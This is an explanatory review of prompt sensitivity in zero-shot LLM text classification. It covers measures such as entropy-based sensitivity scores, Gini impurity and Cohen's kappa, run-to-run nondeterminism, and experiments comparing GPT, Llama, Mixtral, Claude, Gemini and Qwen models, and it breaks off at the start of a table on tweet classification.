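# Prompt sensitivity in zero-shot text classification: differences between language model families and the effect of chain-of-thought prompting

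## What prompt sensitivity is and how it is measured

Prompt sensitivity is the extent to which a large language model's answers change when the written request changes but the task does not. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that computes which pieces of text are likely to follow a given text. The prompt consists of the request and the text the model has to work on. Political scientists, sociologists and economists now use these models to sort large collections of text into categories, which they used to do by hiring human coders or training a separate program.

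In zero-shot classification, the researcher describes the task in the prompt, adds the text and asks for a category. The model gets no further training and sees no labelled examples. (Researchers call a prompt that includes labelled examples few-shot.) A conventional classifier learns what the categories mean from its training data, but in zero-shot classification only the prompt defines them, so the prompt's wording can affect the results in ways the researcher never intended.

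A model might be asked to label this film review as positive or negative: "The acting is superb, but I looked at my watch every ten minutes." *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used for a task of this kind. Some are bare cues that follow the review with "All in all, the film was", which the model has to complete. The cue doesn't mention sentiment or limit the answer to the two labels. Other prompts are instructions, such as "Determine sentiment of the sentence using following options: negative; positive." and a reworded version, "Decide whether the sentiment of the sentence is: negative or positive." Neither instruction specifies how to label a mixed review. A longer prompt could do so by defining the labels. For example, "positive" might mean that the reviewer would recommend the film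 on balance, despite complaints about its length.

### Surface changes and content changes

Replacing "Determine sentiment" with "Decide whether the sentiment" is a surface change, because the model receives the same information either way. Adding the definitions is a content change. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) make this distinction explicitly in *Much Ado about Prompting*. Their surface variations cover formatting (headings and bullet points or plain prose), framing (for instance, telling the model that it is a behavioural economist) and phrasing.

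A changed label is a fault if it follows a surface change to the prompt, but if it follows a definition added by the researcher, it may show that the definition worked. For the review above, a rule that sets aside complaints about length should make "positive" more likely, and a model that ignored the rule would look perfectly stable because its label wouldn't change.

Published work uses the term "prompt sensitivity" for responses to changes in both wording and content. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) built 64 prompts for each of 14 political science tasks by including or omitting each of six components: a role, a definition of the topic, classification rules, alternative wordings of the label, a description of the source study and its data, and a cue to reason step by step. They describe the result as sensitivity to small changes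 in the prompt. But much of what they measured is a response to content, because a prompt without the definition and rules sets a vaguer task.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, come closer to pure surface changes. They had language models rewrite a task description by altering its length or adding superfluous words while keeping the meaning, until they had 30 versions including the original. Some rewordings still changed more than the surface. One task is to decide whether or not a hypothesis follows from a premise, with contradiction and neutrality combined into a single answer, but several rewordings list them as separate options. The rest of the prompt, including the list of categories, stayed fixed. This limits the problem, but a few of the 30 versions probably offered three options in one place and two in another.

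### Two ways of reading a label

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Before generating each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To classify a text, the researcher has to convert the generated tokens or their probabilities into a category label.

One method compares the probabilities the model assigns to "positive" and "negative" as the next token after the prompt, and picks the label with the higher probability. This always yields a label, even when both probabilities are tiny and another token was far more likely. For example, the most likely next word after "All in all, the film was" may well be "a". The method also requires access to the probabilities, which developers of closed models often restrict.

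The other method lets the model generate text and then searches that text for a label. Pecher and colleagues, who used both methods, allowed up to 50 tokens, converted the output to lower case and looked for each label as a separate word. If they found no label, or more than one, they recorded a failure. Under that rule, "Mostly positive, with one negative remark about the pacing" fails because it contains both labels, although a human reader would classify it as positive.

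A failed extraction of this sort counts as a wrong answer in the accuracy figure. If one prompt wording produces one-word replies and another produces full sentences, the second will score lower even if the model classifies every review the same way, and the difference will look like prompt sensitivity. Errica and colleagues put unusable answers into an extra category, "N/A", so a text whose answers alternate between "positive" and an unreadable reply counts as unstable. Çelebi and Penczynski avoided most of the problem by requiring a fixed machine-readable format and keeping that instruction the same in every prompt.

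The effect can be very large. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompt templates. When they scored the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When they instead had a second language model compare the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. They conclude that much of the sensitivity in earlier work comes from the scoring. *My Answer is C* (2024) supports this conclusion. It found that in multiple-choice tests, first-token probabilities often indicated a different answer from the one the model then wrote, and varied more with the format of the prompt. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more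 robust, except for Mistral, whose first token and written answer matched and for which the two methods did about equally well. All of this evidence comes from question answering, so the effect of scoring may be different when models classify reviews or speeches.

The choice of method also confounds comparisons between models. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tried 320 prompt formats on 53 tasks. The median difference between the best and worst format was 17 percentage points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6 points for GPT-3.5. They read LLaMA's answers from probabilities, but they could not see GPT-3.5's full probabilities, so they checked whether its output began with the exact answer. Some unknown part of the 11-point gap between the models may come from this difference in method.

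### Model families, instruction tuning and reasoning

Prompt sensitivity is how much a single model's results vary between prompts. It needs to be kept separate from the difference between models on the same prompt, which may be large even if wording has no effect on any model's results.

A model family is a line of models from one developer that share a name and a design, often in several sizes. The families that recur in the literature are GPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini and the downloadable Gemma (both Google), LLaMA (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba) and Mistral (Mistral AI). Families are hard to compare because their models also differ in size and release date. In the set of 13 models that Nakamura and colleagues used, the Mistral model has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and dates from May 2024, while GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026. If the Mistral model proves more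 sensitive, the reason could be its developer's methods, its small size or two years of general progress, and the comparison cannot separate these. Çelebi and Penczynski use two versions of Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters, both of which Alibaba released in February 2026. Comparing these isolates the effect of size better, though their designs still differ somewhat: the larger version uses only 17 billion of its parameters at a time. OpenAI does not disclose the size of GPT 5.4 or of its "nano" version.

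Models also differ in how they are trained. A base model has only learned to continue text, and may respond to an instruction by writing more of it. Instruction tuning further trains a model to follow written instructions. Hua and colleagues point out that the task collections used for this tuning phrase instructions in many different ways, so tuned models should react little to rewording. Reports that these models are highly sensitive are therefore surprising, which is one reason Hua and colleagues examined whether the measurement was at fault. Pecher and colleagues ran five models in both base and tuned form, which allows a direct comparison.

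Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out reasoning steps before it gives its label, usually with a phrase such as "think step by step". The model computes each token from all the text before it, so it computes the label partly from these steps. In direct answering, the model gives the label first. A reasoning mode is a built-in setting that makes the model produce reasoning before it answers, even if the prompt doesn't ask for it. Çelebi and Penczynski tested GPT models with five reasoning levels, from off to extra high, and Qwen models whose reasoning can only be switched on or off.

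Adding a chain-of-thought cue to a prompt does not always make a model reason before it answers. Nakamura and colleagues print complete prompts in which "Let's think step by step" comes shortly before an instruction to answer only Yes or No. Unless a model reasons by default, following that instruction prevents it from writing out any steps, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding another phrase to the prompt. When a model does write out its reasoning, its label is harder to extract. The probabilities at the end of the prompt are then for the first word of the reasoning, and a search for label words will find both labels in any text that weighs one against the other. The researcher has to ask for a clearly marked final answer and read only that.

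### Measures based on accuracy

Most studies start from accuracy, the share of texts on which the model's label matches a reference label, normally from human coders. When categories are very uneven, accuracy flatters a lazy classifier: if 90 of 100 reviews are positive, a model that always answers "positive" scores 90%. Macro-F1 corrects for this. For each category it combines precision (how many of the texts given that label deserve it) and recall (how many of the texts that deserve the label receive it) into F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and then takes the plain average over categories. The lazy classifier gets 0.95 on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.47. Some studies prefer Krippendorff's alpha, which treats model and human as two coders and corrects their agreement for chance:

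alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected from the mix of labels)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

With accuracies A₁ to Aₙ from n prompts, the simplest measure of sensitivity is the spread:

spread = max(A₁, …, Aₙ) − min(A₁, …, Aₙ)

The spread between the best and worst prompts shows how much performance a researcher could lose through an unlucky choice of prompt. But it depends on only those two prompts, and it can only stay the same or grow as prompts are added. Sclar and colleagues therefore treat the spread over ten formats as a lower bound. This also means that spreads from 10 prompts and from 320 are not comparable.

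The standard deviation uses every prompt. With Ā for the mean accuracy,

standard deviation = √[ (1/n) × Σ (Aᵢ − Ā)² ]

Two models can have the same standard deviation across prompts but different spreads. If one model scores 85% with nine prompts and 60% with a tenth, its mean is 82.5%, its standard deviation is 7.5 points and its spread is 25 points. A second model that scores 75% with five prompts and 90% with five others has the same mean and standard deviation, but its spread is 15 points. The first model's variation comes from one bad prompt that can be avoided, while the second model's scores vary across the whole set of prompts.

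Neither measure shows whether individual labels change from one prompt to another. Suppose prompt A gets reviews 1 to 20 wrong, prompt B gets reviews 21 to 40 wrong, and both are right on the other 60. Each scores 80 out of 100, so the spread and the standard deviation are zero, but the prompts disagree on the first 40 reviews. Someone using the labels to compare comedies with thrillers, for example, could reach different conclusions depending on the prompt.

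McNemar's test, which Çelebi and Penczynski rely on, has the same limitation. It compares the number of texts that only A gets right with the number that only B gets right. Both numbers are 20 here, so the test finds no effect. A null result means that a rewording did not shift accuracy in either direction, but it doesn't show how many labels changed.

Hua and colleagues found that Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely varied across 12 prompt templates when they scored the model's written answers. But when human annotators checked 50 of the questions, they found 7 that the model answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

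### Measures based on labels

Measures of the second sort follow each text across prompts. Errica and colleagues define a sensitivity score for this purpose. Let p(c) be the share of rewordings under which text x receives label c, and let C be the number of categories. The score is the entropy of those shares, divided by its largest possible value:

S(x) = −[ Σ p(c) × ln p(c) ] / ln C

A text's score is 0 when its label never changes and 1 when the prompt rewordings produce every category equally often. A model's score is the average over all texts. The measure requires no reference labels, so researchers can compute it before anyone has coded the texts by hand.

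Suppose a model labels the review of the superbly acted, overlong film "positive" under 24 of 30 rewordings of the prompt and "negative" under the other 6. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50, and dividing by ln 2 = 0.69 gives a score of about 0.72. That is high for a text that keeps its label four times out of five, because entropy rises steeply as soon as a second label appears. In a task with six categories, the same 24 to 6 split between two of them scores only 0.28, so scores from tasks with different numbers of categories are not directly comparable. A model's average score can also hide a few very sensitive texts. If 10 texts in 100 score 0.72 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.07.

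Gini impurity does a similar job. It is the probability that two random draws from the shares, with replacement, give different labels:

Gini = 1 − Σ p(c)²

With two labels, Gini impurity reduces to 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of either label, and its maximum is 0.5. The text in the example has a Gini impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and a sensitivity score of 0.72.

The formula can be applied to any set of labels, so a reader has to check what produced them. Nakamura and colleagues apply it to the labels that one model gives under 64 prompts and to the labels that 13 models give under one prompt, which correspond to the two gaps described earlier. *LLMs are One-Shot URL Classifiers and Explainers* (2024) applies it to five runs of an identical prompt. Four matching labels out of five also give 0.32 there, even though the wording does not change.

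Errica and colleagues pair their score with a measure named consistency, and the name invites misunderstanding. It compares two texts, x and x′, that belong to the same correct category:

consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ × Σ |p(c | x) − p(c | x′)|

Here p(c | x) is the share of rewordings for which text x receives label c. If the example review splits 24 to 6 and another positive review comes out "positive" all 30 times, their consistency is 1 − ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8. The average over all pairs of texts in a category shows whether rewording affects them alike. If it does, and sensitivity is high, the prompt is the likely cause. If it does not, some of the texts may themselves be hard to classify. Unlike the sensitivity score, consistency needs reference labels. Neither score measures the quality of the classifications, since a model that answers "negative" to everything has a sensitivity of 0 and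 a consistency of 1.

All of these measures detect a change only when the predicted label changes. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) observe in *POSIX* that the probability a model gives to a response can vary considerably between wordings even when the response stays the same. For example, if the probability of "positive" fell from 95% to 55%, none of the measures above would change.

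### Run-to-run variation

A label may also change when nothing in the prompt has. Most systems choose each token by a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and a setting named temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives each possible token i a raw score yᵢ, and the temperature T enters when the system converts scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σ exp(yⱼ / T)

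If "positive" scores 2, "negative" scores 1, and we ignore all other tokens, the probability of "positive" is 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99.9% at 0.1. At temperature 0 the system takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

In practice it often does not. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can differ from one run to the next. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. Every later token then depends on the changed text, an effect that *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes as a ripple.

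Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks with the temperature at 0. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. (The gap of up to 70% in their abstract is between two composite scores, one that counts a question as right if any run got it right and one that counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong.) When they ran the smaller Llama 3 on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, the outputs were identical every time, so they suspect that the variation comes from the way commercial services process many requests together. These models are now old, but the problem persists. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) report that 2% to 12% of labels change between identical runs, depending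 on the model and the task.

Across repeated runs, a model's wording varies far more than its choice of answer. Atil and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with worked examples in the prompt, made the same choice in all ten runs on 95% of the questions in one task, but did not produce identical text in all ten runs on any question. They also found that longer outputs were associated with less agreement between runs. They did not test chain-of-thought prompting, but it lengthens outputs by design, so comparing it with direct answering requires repeated runs even more than other comparisons do.

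Run-to-run variation can be mistaken for prompt sensitivity. If a model labels a review "negative" in one run out of ten regardless of the prompt's wording, a researcher who tries 30 rewordings once each will see about three "negative" labels and compute a sensitivity score of about 0.47, even though wording had no effect. Researchers can check for this by running each prompt several times and testing whether labels differ more between prompts than between runs of the same prompt. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the need for these repeats but does not remove it, and it is not always possible. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

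## Experiments that reword the prompt and keep its meaning

The most direct way to measure the effect of wording is to keep the task, texts and categories fixed, change only how the prompt expresses them, and see which labels change. Early experiments of this kind varied the layout. Sclar and colleagues altered features such as the spacing, punctuation and capitalisation around the parts of a prompt. In the most extreme case they found, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B on one task differed by 76 percentage points between two layouts. Their prompts also contained worked examples, so each new layout altered the examples as well as the request, and the result does not carry over directly to zero-shot classification.

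### Thirty rewordings of five tasks

Errica and colleagues reworded zero-shot prompts for models from three developers: Meta's Llama 3 (the version with 70 billion parameters), Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. All four date from between late 2023 and August 2024. The models sorted texts from five English datasets:

- TREC has 500 questions, which the model sorts by the kind of answer they call for: number, location, person, description, entity or abbreviation.
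- CommitmentBank (CB) has 250 pairs of a premise and a hypothesis. The model decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither.
- RTE has 2,490 pairs of the same kind but only two answers: the hypothesis follows, or it does not.
- DBPedia has 2,000 texts in 14 categories, such as company, athlete, village and film.
- Web of Science (WoS) has 2,000 texts from seven research fields.

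The basic version of each prompt, which they call "simple", consists of a task description and a list of the categories. They reworded only the description, and used 30 versions after finding that more did not change the results significantly. They set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed, but Atil and colleagues found that such settings do not completely remove run-to-run variation in GPT-4o and Llama 3. Very small scores in this experiment may therefore not reflect wording at all.

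The models wrote the rewordings. Their lists are similar but not identical, so if each model worked from its own list, some of the difference between models may come from the lists. The rewordings also vary in quality. For TREC, one version begins "Can the answers to the questions be grouped into one of the six categories", and the literal answer to that is "yes" rather than a category. Another asks which "classification system" applies to the answers. For DBPedia, one version mentions companies and educational institutions only as examples of organisations, and artists and athletes only as examples of people. The unchanged category list later in the prompt should correct most misunderstandings, but a model that takes the odd phrasing literally will appear sensitive to rewording even though it is following the instruction.

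### Which models changed their labels

These are the results for Llama 3 and Mixtral with the simple prompt. The figures in brackets are standard deviations of accuracy across the rewordings, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Sensitivity score, Llama 3 | Sensitivity score, Mixtral | Mean accuracy, Llama 3 | Mean accuracy, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 0.127 | 0.223 | 84.8% (8.5) | 73.6% (7.1) |
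| CB | 0.018 | 0.203 | 92.0% (0.5) | 67.2% (4.8) |
| RTE | 0.157 | 0.195 | 56.9% (6.6) | 81.4% (3.7) |
| DBPedia | 0.018 | 0.053 | 94.8% (1.1) | 80.4% (2.5) |
| WoS | 0.043 | 0.112 | 62.7% (0.8) | 60.6% (1.9) |

The scores are easier to interpret as numbers of changed labels. On CB, which has three categories, a text scores 0.13 if its label changes under just one of the 30 rewordings. Llama 3's average of 0.018 would therefore result if about one text in seven changed its label once and the rest never did. Mixtral's average of 0.203 would result if every text changed its label under nearly two of the 30 rewordings. In practice, some texts account for far more of the changes than others.

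Llama 3 has the lower sensitivity score on all five datasets, but its accuracy varies more than Mixtral's on TREC and RTE. This may be because more of Mixtral's label changes cancelled out, with corrected labels offsetting newly wrong ones. Which model is more sensitive on TREC therefore depends on whether one measures changes in individual labels or in the overall error rate.

The accuracy gap between the models on a task is usually larger than the effect of wording on either model, and which model is more accurate depends on the task. Llama 3 is 25 points more accurate than Mixtral on CB but 24 points less accurate on RTE, although both tasks concern the relation between a premise and a hypothesis. On WoS, the models differ by only 2 points.

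Low sensitivity is also a poor indicator of accuracy. On WoS, Llama 3 rarely changes its label, but more than a third of its labels are wrong. When the CB prompt includes one worked example per category, Mixtral's sensitivity score is only 0.017, about the same as Llama 3's with the simple prompt, but its accuracy is 65%.

The GPT models make it harder still to rank the families. In an earlier run of the experiment, the team used ten rewordings per task, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a score that they had not yet divided by its maximum. Dividing by that maximum puts the results for the simple prompt on the same scale as the scores above:

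| Dataset | Llama 3 | Mixtral | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| CB | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| RTE | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| DBPedia | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| WoS | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The models' stability ranking depends on the dataset. GPT-4o is the most stable of the four on TREC but the least stable on RTE. Mixtral ranks last on TREC and DBPedia, and GPT-3.5 ranks last on CB and WoS. Llama 3 is the most stable on the other four of the five datasets. This is the closest result to a general pattern, but Llama 3 is only one model from one family, and it is also larger than Mixtral.

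The two GPT models also differ from each other. GPT-3.5 scores three times as high as GPT-4o on CB but lower on RTE. The difference between these two versions is as large as many of the differences between developers, so a result for "GPT" means little without the version.

GPT-4o's high score on RTE may be partly due to the faulty rewordings that list contradiction and neutrality as separate options. A model that follows such a rewording closely may well reply "neutral", which is not one of the categories. GPT-4o's accuracy with the simple prompt was only 53% in this run, close to chance on a balanced task with two answers. When the team added a description of each category, its accuracy rose to 90% and its score fell from 0.51 to 0.12. This suggests that GPT-4o could already do the task and that the prompt had not made clear which answers were allowed.

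The choice of rewordings also affects the results for a single model. Llama 3's average accuracy on RTE was 72% with ten rewordings and 57% in a run with 30. Other details may have changed between the runs, but a 15-point drop with the same model and dataset is a reason not to treat any of these numbers as a fixed property of the model. Errica and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of their measures, not as an extensive benchmark.

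### What happens when the prompt says more

The experiment also included a longer prompt that changes the content of the simple one by describing each category in detail. The team reworded its task description in the same way as before, so the results show whether better-defined categories make a model less sensitive to the wording of the rest of the prompt.

Detailed descriptions lowered Mixtral's sensitivity score on CB from 0.203 to 0.013 and raised its accuracy from 67% to 79%. For Llama 3 on RTE, they raised the score from 0.157 to 0.213 and lowered accuracy from 57% to 51%. Llama 3 lost more accuracy on DBPedia, where it fell from 95% to 74% as the score rose from 0.018 to 0.058, while Mixtral's accuracy rose by 6 points. Detailed descriptions therefore don't reliably reduce sensitivity, and a prompt that improves one model's results can worsen another's. Errica and colleagues conclude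 that developers should take care when they replace one model with another and keep the old prompt.

On RTE, a worked example of each category had a more uniform effect. Sensitivity scores fell to 0.048 for Llama 3 and 0.046 for Mixtral. Their accuracies were 82% and 85%, which narrowed the accuracy gap between them from 24 points to 3. On DBPedia, however, the examples reduced Llama 3's accuracy by 12 points, and on WoS they raised Mixtral's sensitivity score from 0.112 to 0.142.

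Short additions that addressed a specific confusion worked better than general descriptions. To find such confusions, the team sorted the TREC questions by Llama 3's sensitivity score. The ten least stable all asked for a date:

- "When did the Hindenberg crash?" (0.67)
- "When is the summer solstice?" (0.67)
- "When was Algeria colonized?" (0.66)
- "When was the Boston tea party?" (0.66)
- "When did John F. Kennedy get elected as President?" (0.61)
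- "When was the telephone invented?" (0.58)
- "When was Hiroshima bombed?" (0.57)
- "What is Susan B. Anthony's birthday?" (0.56)
- "When did Hawaii become a state?" (0.55)
- "When is St. Patrick's Day?" (0.54)

These are high scores. With six categories, a question whose labels split evenly among three of them scores 0.61. The questions are easy for a person to understand, but the categories are hard to apply. TREC counts a date as a number, but the simple prompt doesn't include this rule, and "entity" or "description" might seem just as suitable. Without such a rule, small differences in wording were enough to change the label.

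The team then added one sentence to the prompt: "Note that questions about dates count as elements of class Number." The average score of the ten questions fell from 0.61 to 0.21. The number of correct labels from Llama 3 rose from 152 to 259 out of 300 (ten questions under 30 rewordings each). The solstice question went from 13 correct labels out of 30 to all 30. The question about Hiroshima improved least, from 21 to 24, and the question about Kennedy's election went from 10 to only 15.

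Part of this improvement may come from selection. The team picked the ten worst questions out of 500, and almost any change to the prompt would probably have moved some of them back towards the average. A repair guided by the team's consistency measure is more convincing because it allows a rough comparison with questions that the repair did not target. Of five questions in the category "entity", three asked about colours (of indigo, a giraffe's tongue and yak milk). Llama 3 had labelled these correctly under 0, 3 and 0 of the 30 rewordings. After the team added a sentence saying that questions about colours count as entities, it labelled all three correctly every time. The other two questions, about barometers and types of twins, stayed at 4 and 15 correct labels.

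The colour questions also show that the sensitivity score can miss errors. If the model gives a question the same wrong label under all 30 rewordings, the question's score is 0. To find such errors, a researcher needs some texts with correct labels.

A third repair involved questions such as "What is the chunnel?" and "What is amoxicillin?", which TREC files under "description". The team told the model that questions starting with "What is" or "What are", or asking for a meaning, generally belong in that category. Each of the ten selected questions had received between 0 and 16 correct labels out of 30, and the new sentence raised this to at least 22. But the rule is much broader than the ones about dates and colours. "What is Susan B. Anthony's birthday?" also starts with "What is", but its correct category is "number". The results cover only the selected questions, not the whole test set,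 so it is unclear how many others the sentence would cause the model to mislabel.

The repairs suggest that prompt sensitivity is not simply a defect in the model. Llama 3's labels varied most with wording where the prompt left the correct answer unclear. Its least stable TREC categories were description, entity and number, and the researchers report that they also found many of these questions ambiguous, especially in the first two categories. On CB, the neutral statements were the hardest to classify. A perfectly stable model would have to keep to one reading of an ambiguous category, which might not be the one the dataset's creators intended.

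### Paraphrased opinion questions

Errica's experiment does not include Claude or Gemini. *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek Reasoner, a model that reasons before it answers.

The researchers used a version of ChatGPT to write 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work culture and education, and five paraphrases of each. One researcher checked the paraphrases and corrected about 7%. The models had to reply with exactly "Yes", "No" or "Neither", at temperature 0. No answer counts as correct, so the experiment measures only whether a model's answer stays the same across paraphrases. The experiment rewords the question and keeps the instruction fixed, which differs from ordinary text classification, where a researcher classifying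 film reviews would reword the instruction and not the review.

For each question, Alhetelah and Ahmad calculated the share of a model's answers that matched its most common answer across the paraphrases. DeepSeek Reasoner averaged about 91%, Gemini between 90% and 91%, and Claude about 90%. With 1,000 paraphrases, one percentage point is about ten answers, so these three models are nearly equal. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 had lower averages and wider margins of error, although the researchers describe all five models as highly consistent.

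The differences look much larger in their other measure of stability, Cohen's kappa. It compares a model's answers to the original questions with its answers to the paraphrases and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Claude had a kappa of 0.665, Gemini 0.642 and DeepSeek Reasoner 0.638, but Llama 3 had only 0.312 and GPT-3.5 only 0.307. As the researchers acknowledge, kappa depends heavily on how varied a model's answers are, so these scores do not show that Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 change their answers about twice as often as the other models.

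A model that changes its answers more often than another can still have a higher kappa, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. If a model answers "Yes" to 90% of all questions and "No" to the rest, chance alone would produce agreement of 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). If it gives the same answer to a question and its paraphrase 87.5% of the time, its kappa is about 0.31. If a second model says "Yes" and "No" equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and repeating its answer 83% of the time gives it a kappa of 0.66.

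A similar effect may explain the low scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The two gave the same answer to 92.9% of the questions, far more than any other pair. Two models from different developers would agree that often if both answered "Yes" to nearly everything. Their lower raw averages suggest that they were somewhat less stable than the other three, but it is hard to tell from kappa how much less.

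When the questions were reworded, Claude's answers were about as stable as those of Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner, but Claude agreed with the other models on only 33% to 48% of the questions. Gemini agreed with GPT-3.5 and with Llama 3 on 77% to 79%. Replacing Gemini with Claude would therefore change far more answers than keeping Gemini and rewording the questions. Claude may have disagreed more because it chose "Neither" more often than the others, as a model trained to avoid taking sides might, but the agreement figures alone cannot confirm this.

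The paraphrases are also looser than rewordings of a classification prompt would normally be. One original question is whether higher education should be free for students. Its paraphrases include whether governments should eliminate university tuition fees, whether it would be fair to make university education "accessible without financial burden", and whether the model supports publicly funded college for all citizens. A person could consistently think that free education would be fair but that governments should not pay for it. Eliminating fees would still leave students with living costs, and not every student is a citizen. Some of the changed answers may be reasonable responses to different questions, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of wording.

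Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that robustness to paraphrasing depends more on alignment (training that shapes how a model behaves towards users) and on the design of the model's reasoning than on its size. Their data cannot establish this, because they compare five models from five developers, the sizes of four are not public, and only one, DeepSeek Reasoner, is a specialised reasoning model. It came out slightly ahead, which fits the idea that reasoning makes answers more stable. But Gemini 2.0 Flash did almost as well, and the researchers did not classify it as a reasoning model.

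### Results for newer models

In a master's project, *Evaluating Prompt Brittleness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, Sanghvi (2026) tested two later Gemini models, 2.5 Flash and the smaller 2.5 Flash-Lite, with about 11,800 queries. Two of the tasks are classification tasks. In SST-2, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and MNLI, like CB, consists of pairs of a premise and a hypothesis. The other tasks are answering school-level science questions and retrieving information from Wikipedia. Sanghvi varied the prompts with templates, paraphrases, small edits to individual tokens, and descriptions of the model's role or of the user.

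Sentiment labels were consistent across these variations. On MNLI, a structured prompt improved the results, and on the science questions performance depended strongly on the form of the prompt. This agrees in part with the earlier run of Errica's experiment, in which all four models had their highest sensitivity scores on RTE, which is also an inference task. A plausible reason is that most people and most training texts use "positive" and "negative" in roughly the same way, whereas the line between a neutral statement and a contradiction depends on conventions that a short prompt rarely explains. But some of the RTE rewordings were faulty and Sanghvi studied a single family, so the evidence for a general difference between sentiment and inference tasks is weak.

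Models differ in sentiment analysis, even if wording matters little there. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with a basic prompt, a GPT model and a Gemini model reached accuracies of 91% and 85% on SST-2.

Most of Gemini's errors were positive sentences that it labelled "negative". It correctly labelled 99% of the negative sentences but only 72% of the positive ones. After the researchers added one worked example, it correctly labelled 81% of the positive sentences, and the macro-F1 gap between the models narrowed from 6 points to 2.

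On SB10k, a set of German tweets with a third category for neutral texts, the same basic prompt gave accuracies of 62% for GPT and 52% for Gemini. Both models missed many neutral tweets, with GPT recognising 52% of them and Gemini 37%. Here, adding worked examples did not close the gap in macro-F1, which was 8 points with the basic prompt, 6 with one example and 10 with several. These results show that the difference between model families depends on the prompt, and that the effect of changing the prompt depends on the family. They do not measure the effect of rewording, because adding examples changes the content of the prompt.

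The form of a prompt can still strongly affect a more recent GPT model's answers. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.4 whether contract clauses contained a covenant not to sue, a promise not to bring certain legal claims. With a standard prompt that included worked examples, the model was right in 83 of 154 cases (54%). It answered "Yes" to almost 99% of the clauses, although "Yes" was correct for only about half. When the researchers removed the examples and kept the rule, the clause and a request to answer yes or no, the model was right in 143 cases (93%) and answered "Yes" to 45% of the clauses.

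The 39-point difference is in the opposite direction from the RTE result, where examples made Llama 3 and Mixtral more accurate. It comes from changing the prompt's content on one legal task, so it can't be used to estimate how GPT-5.4 would respond to rewording alone. But it is evidence against the assumption that newer models are no longer sensitive to prompts. GPT-5.4 did well with the shorter prompt, so the cause was not a lack of ability.

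None of these experiments measures the accuracy of recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models on the same set of reworded classification prompts. Çelebi and Penczynski come closer for two model families. They make surface changes to prompts for GPT 5.4 and Qwen 3.5, and also vary how much the models reason.

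## Evidence from annotating research texts

The rewording experiments mostly used standard test datasets. Social scientists work with manifestos, speeches and tweets, and their categories often come from a theory, for example whether a diplomat's speech treats climate change as a threat to security. Experiments on this material usually change the information in the prompt as well as its wording, so few isolate the effect of wording. But they cover more tasks and models, and some record how much human coders disagree about the same texts.

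### Early tests on tweets and headlines

Mu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*, compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-OA, a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that the organisation LAION had tuned to follow instructions. The models labelled six sets of English tweets. Four tasks were to detect complaints, bragging, sarcasm and offensive language. The other two were to identify a tweet's stance on COVID-19 vaccination and to classify whether a reply to a rumour supported, denied, questioned or merely commented on it.

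Two of the comparisons come close to surface changes. One compares placing the same instruction before the tweet with placing it after. The other replaces the category names with near-synonyms, such as "grievance" for "complaint". The table gives the resulting differences in accuracy in percentage points. For the category names, the difference is the spread across three to five sets of names.

| Task | Moving the instruction, GPT-3.5 | Moving the instruction, LLaMA-OA | Renaming categories, GPT-3.5 | Renaming categories, LLaMA-OA |
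|---|---|---|---|---|
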